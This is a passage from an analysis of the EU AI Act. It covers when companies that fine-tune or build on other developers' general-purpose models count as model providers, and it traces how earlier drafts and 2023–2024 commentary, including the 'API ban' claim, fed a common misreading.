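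Other rules cover part of this gap. If the clinic software is high-risk, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with suppliers on the information needed to comply. Hacker and Holweg write that any company can also be liable under national tort law for harm caused by a careless modification. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by December 2026, treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want that status to depend on the AI Act's test for new providers. If courts agreed and also adopted the one-third criterion, most companies that fine-tune models would not count as manufacturers under the directive either.

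### Products near the threshold

In July 2025, the European Commission thought few modifications met its criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". It expects the number to rise as companies spend more computation on modifying models.

Developers already use a lot of compute in the later stages of training. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training, everything after the first long run, may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI was training its own model, but an outside company that did the same to another developer's model would have used two thirds as much compute as the original training, twice the one-third threshold. In general, a modifier exceeds the threshold when its own training makes up more than a quarter of the total compute.

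Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, may be an example. It built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Reports suggest that most of the computation behind Composer 2 came from Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used at least as much computation as the original training, and so at least three times the threshold, and would very probably be the provider of the modified model in the EU. Some doubt would remain about how to count computation in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many trial answers and learns from their scores. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines do not make clear whether the computation spent writing those answers counts.

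Cursor would struggle to avoid the duties by arguing that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose. The European Commission's April draft guidelines gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might be too narrow. The final guidelines drop that example and treat code as a form of text.

The AI Office is more likely to contact a company in this position informally first than to start with a fine. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

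## Where does the misreading come from?

The belief that building on an API makes a company a model provider doesn't seem to come from any single text. One early draft of the Act would probably have put general-purpose duties on some products built on an API. Commentators later reported duties for API users (in 2023) and for anyone who altered a model (in 2024). The drafts and the reporting are on record, but their influence on what companies believe today is inferred.

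### General-purpose systems in the Council's draft

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. In 2022 the member states' governments added some in the Council, but for systems rather than models. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers approved that December, contained an Article 4b on "general purpose AI systems". The article would have extended some of the requirements for high-risk systems to these, because a customer might build one into something high-risk. A later implementing act was to specify how the requirements would apply, after a consultation and an impact assessment, so companies could not yet tell what their duties would be.

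Under this draft, a company could have had general-purpose duties without training any model. If the Lisbon company had built an all-round office assistant on another company's model and sold it under its own name, it would have been the provider of a general-purpose system, and Article 4b would probably have applied to it. Today's misreading would have been nearly right in 2022, at least for products with many uses.

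Many startups thought the draft covered them. For the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), the German initiative appliedAI and its partner associations surveyed 113 startups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden between mid-October and mid-November 2022. They asked whether the startups considered their AI system "general purpose", defined in the questionnaire as a system that performs generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, question answering or translation, and that "may be used in different contexts". Respondents could answer yes, no or not sure. Of the 112 that answered, 45%, or about 50, said yes.

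appliedAI concluded that these startups would be subject to "the obligations of GPAI providers", and Allied for Startups' *Exploring the impact of the AI Act on Startups in Europe survey* passed the finding on in similar words. In 2022 "GPAI" referred to systems. A reader who comes across the same sentence now will probably take it to mean that nearly half of Europe's AI startups have the duties in Article 53.

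The survey cannot support that, because it had no question about who trained the model inside the product. A startup selling speech recognition could truthfully answer yes, although a model that only transcribes speech is not a GPAI model under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The sample was also small, and appliedAI acknowledges that it did not check how well respondents knew the Act. About a third had not looked into it before the survey. Answers came through national AI associations, which may have attracted companies already worried about regulation. The survey closed shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

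No later survey seems to have asked companies that build on APIs whether they consider themselves model providers, so nobody can say how common the belief is.

The survey suggests why startups wanted to classify themselves early. In it, Björn Hovstadius of AI Sweden, one of the partner associations, said that even the risk of a "high-risk" or "General Purpose" label creates uncertainty, which venture capitalists hate. One investor advised startups to prepare answers about the Act before raising money. A startup that followed this advice in 2022 had to classify itself under a draft that later changed.

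### Foundation models and the "API ban"

On 11 May 2023, two European Parliament committees adopted a version of the Act that instead placed duties on providers of "foundation models", according to Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023). Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition, which covers models trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

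The duties now applied to the model instead of the finished product. The law firm Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* explains that they applied whether the developer supplied the model alone or "embedded in an AI system or product". The duties stayed with the model's provider, but someone reading quickly could conclude that a company takes them on by embedding a model.

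Two days after the vote, Delos Prime published *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023) on the website Technomancers.ai. Prime wrote that the amended Act would ban companies such as OpenAI and Google from providing API access to generative models. Under the heading "API Essentially Banned", Prime argued that a third party that used an API to get a model to do something new would have to have the new function certified, and that the lab would have to give the third party confidential technical information for that purpose. Prime concluded that this would in effect shut startups and hobbyists out of APIs, presumably because labs would rather refuse them access than disclose so much. A repost on a programming blog includes the prediction that only "enterprise-level customers" would keep access.

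The post spread within days. On 15 May, the technology analyst Ben Thompson quoted its opening paragraphs in Stratechery's *Google I/O and the Coming AI Battles* (2023) and called it "a reasonable interpretation". Thompson accepted that the draft contained no explicit ban, but thought one would follow in practice because labs would be liable for everything their customers did through an API. Prime had instead argued that the API customer would need the certificate.

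The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also quoted the API passage in *AI #12*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, and took it to mean that the EU would "ban API access" and require a new registration whenever someone found a new capability. The same issue quoted the investor Paul Graham, who called the draft rules "unbelievably stupid" and wrote that a European founder planning an AI startup might do well to leave first. Other people copied the post to forums and mailing lists.

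Bjarnason corrected the misreading almost at once in *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models*, finding no ban on APIs in Parliament's text. The draft set separate duties for high-risk systems and for foundation models, and stated that the rules for foundation models "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". The developer of a foundation model had to comply with those rules. Bjarnason wrote that a company using the model over an API to add a specialised feature would "probably be fine, as long as the original developer was compliant".

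Prime had confused the two sets of duties, as forum commenters pointed out at the time. The API passage looks like a garbled account of the draft's Article 28, the forerunner of today's Article 25. A company that turned a general model into a recruitment tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, with information from the lab. But adding a feature for booking restaurant tables would not have triggered those requirements, even if nobody had got the model to do that before.

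The alarm about APIs had some basis. Fieldfisher thought that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the draft had been in force. Bjarnason expected trouble for GPT-4 too, because its developer would have had to publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training. If a lab had withdrawn its model from the EU, its API customers would have lost access, but they would not have become responsible for the model.

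Bjarnason's correction divides companies mainly into developers of foundation models and "deployers" who use them, and barely covers a company that builds and sells its own system on someone else's model. A founder who read only this could make the opposite mistake and conclude that a company calling an API has no obligations under the Act.

Prime's claim is a forerunner of today's belief, but Prime wrote that API customers would need certificates for new uses and did not describe them as providers of the model. Both ideas base a company's duties on the model it calls, but those duties depend on the system it builds. There is no evidence that companies that now hold the belief got it from the post.

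### From systems to models

Before the last round of negotiations, the Council's Presidency tried to combine the two approaches. In a note of 28 November 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), it observed that the Council and Parliament had regulated "different parts of the AI value chain" out of the same concerns. It proposed a third term, "general-purpose AI models", with a definition close to the one now in Article 3(63).

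The compromise would still have required providers of general-purpose systems to give information to companies building on them. If deployers could use such a system directly for even one high-risk purpose, its provider would also have had to name the high-risk uses in the instructions and meet adapted requirements. The final Act dropped these separate duties but kept the definition of a general-purpose AI system. Article 3 therefore still describes a company's all-round assistant as "general-purpose AI", a few lines from the definition of the models that have their own chapter.

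The note also had an entry for "downstream provider of an AI system", the term that now describes most companies building on an API, but in place of a definition it had only the words "placeholder/will be added later". The planned negotiating session was eight days away, and the Presidency had already written out the duties of model developers in some detail.

The November 2023 draft required model providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video, and listed this duty with those on technical documentation and copyright policy. Article 50(2) of the final Act gives the marking duty to system providers instead. The Lisbon company does have to mark its chatbot's output, so if it read a summary based on the draft and found that duty on a list for model providers, it might well conclude that the rest of the list applied to it too.

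### Reports on fine-tuning in 2024

The final text raised a new doubt about companies that modify models. In June 2024, *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down the value chain*, by Bertuzzi (2024), who covers AI for the news service MLex, reported that negotiators had added a sentence to recital 109 in technical meetings after the political agreement. The sentence limits a modifier's obligations to the modification. Throughout the negotiations, European companies had heard that the chapter would apply only to model providers such as OpenAI, Mistral and Google DeepMind. But Bertuzzi wrote that "anyone who alters a GPAI model" would have duties in proportion to the change.

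This was a fair reading at the time, because nothing in the Act excluded small changes. Bertuzzi also listed unanswered questions, such as whether a company that adjusted the weights of a model with systemic risk would have to repeat the adversarial testing, and doubted that the AI Office could monitor every company that fine-tunes a model. An official who had helped to draft the Act told MLex that the text contained many "Easter eggs".

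Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, suggested to Bertuzzi that fine-tuning might shift duties significantly only if it gave the resulting application a high-risk purpose. That is close to the logic of Article 25, which concerns AI systems. The Commission later chose a different criterion for models.

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before model providers' duties began to apply. Companies that prepared earlier had to rely on commentary from the preceding year or on the April draft, which set a much lower threshold. Advisers also had reason to err on the side of caution, because a client that wrongly concludes it isn't a model provider risks a fine, whereas the opposite mistake wastes some effort on documents.

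Even on Bertuzzi's reading, a company that only called an API had no duties for the model, because it did not alter the model. But companies speak of "customising" a model both when they fine-tune it, as on the platform Mistral offers its customers, and when they write a long system prompt. A founder who had "customised GPT" only by writing a prompt could easily have thought that the recital applied.

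### Misreadings of the final text

The final wording allows several mistakes that need no help from old drafts or news reports.

| Text | Misreading | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| "Provider" in Article 3(3) | Every provider has the duties in Article 53 | Providers of AI systems are providers too |
| "Under its own name or trademark" in Article 3(3) | Selling a branded chatbot makes a company the provider of the model inside it | The company must also have developed the model or had it developed |
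| Article 25 | Rebranding a model, or changing its purpose, makes a company its provider | The article concerns high-risk systems |
| Recital 97 on integration | Building a model into a product places the model on the market | The rule covers a developer that integrates its "own" model |
| Recital 109 | Any fine-tuning creates a new model with a new provider | The Commission's guidelines require a significant change |

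The last misreading resembles the reporting of 2024, and the others are inferences from the wording. The first two are especially easy to make.

Common shorthand makes the confusion over "provider" worse. Specialists often write "GPAI providers" when they mean providers of GPAI models, as Mätzler does in the title of the article on the AI Office's first requests for information. Lawyers who work on the Act will know that the phrase refers to models, but a founder who knows that their company is a "provider", and whose product is a general-purpose assistant, may reasonably think it describes the company.

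Some guidance on who counts as a model provider is accurate, including that from the law firm CMS and the Commission's *General FAQ*. A guide's vocabulary and date help identify outdated advice. A guide that puts the main duties on "foundation models" or "general purpose AI systems" describes a draft of the Act, and one written before 18 July 2025 cannot take account of the final one-third criterion.
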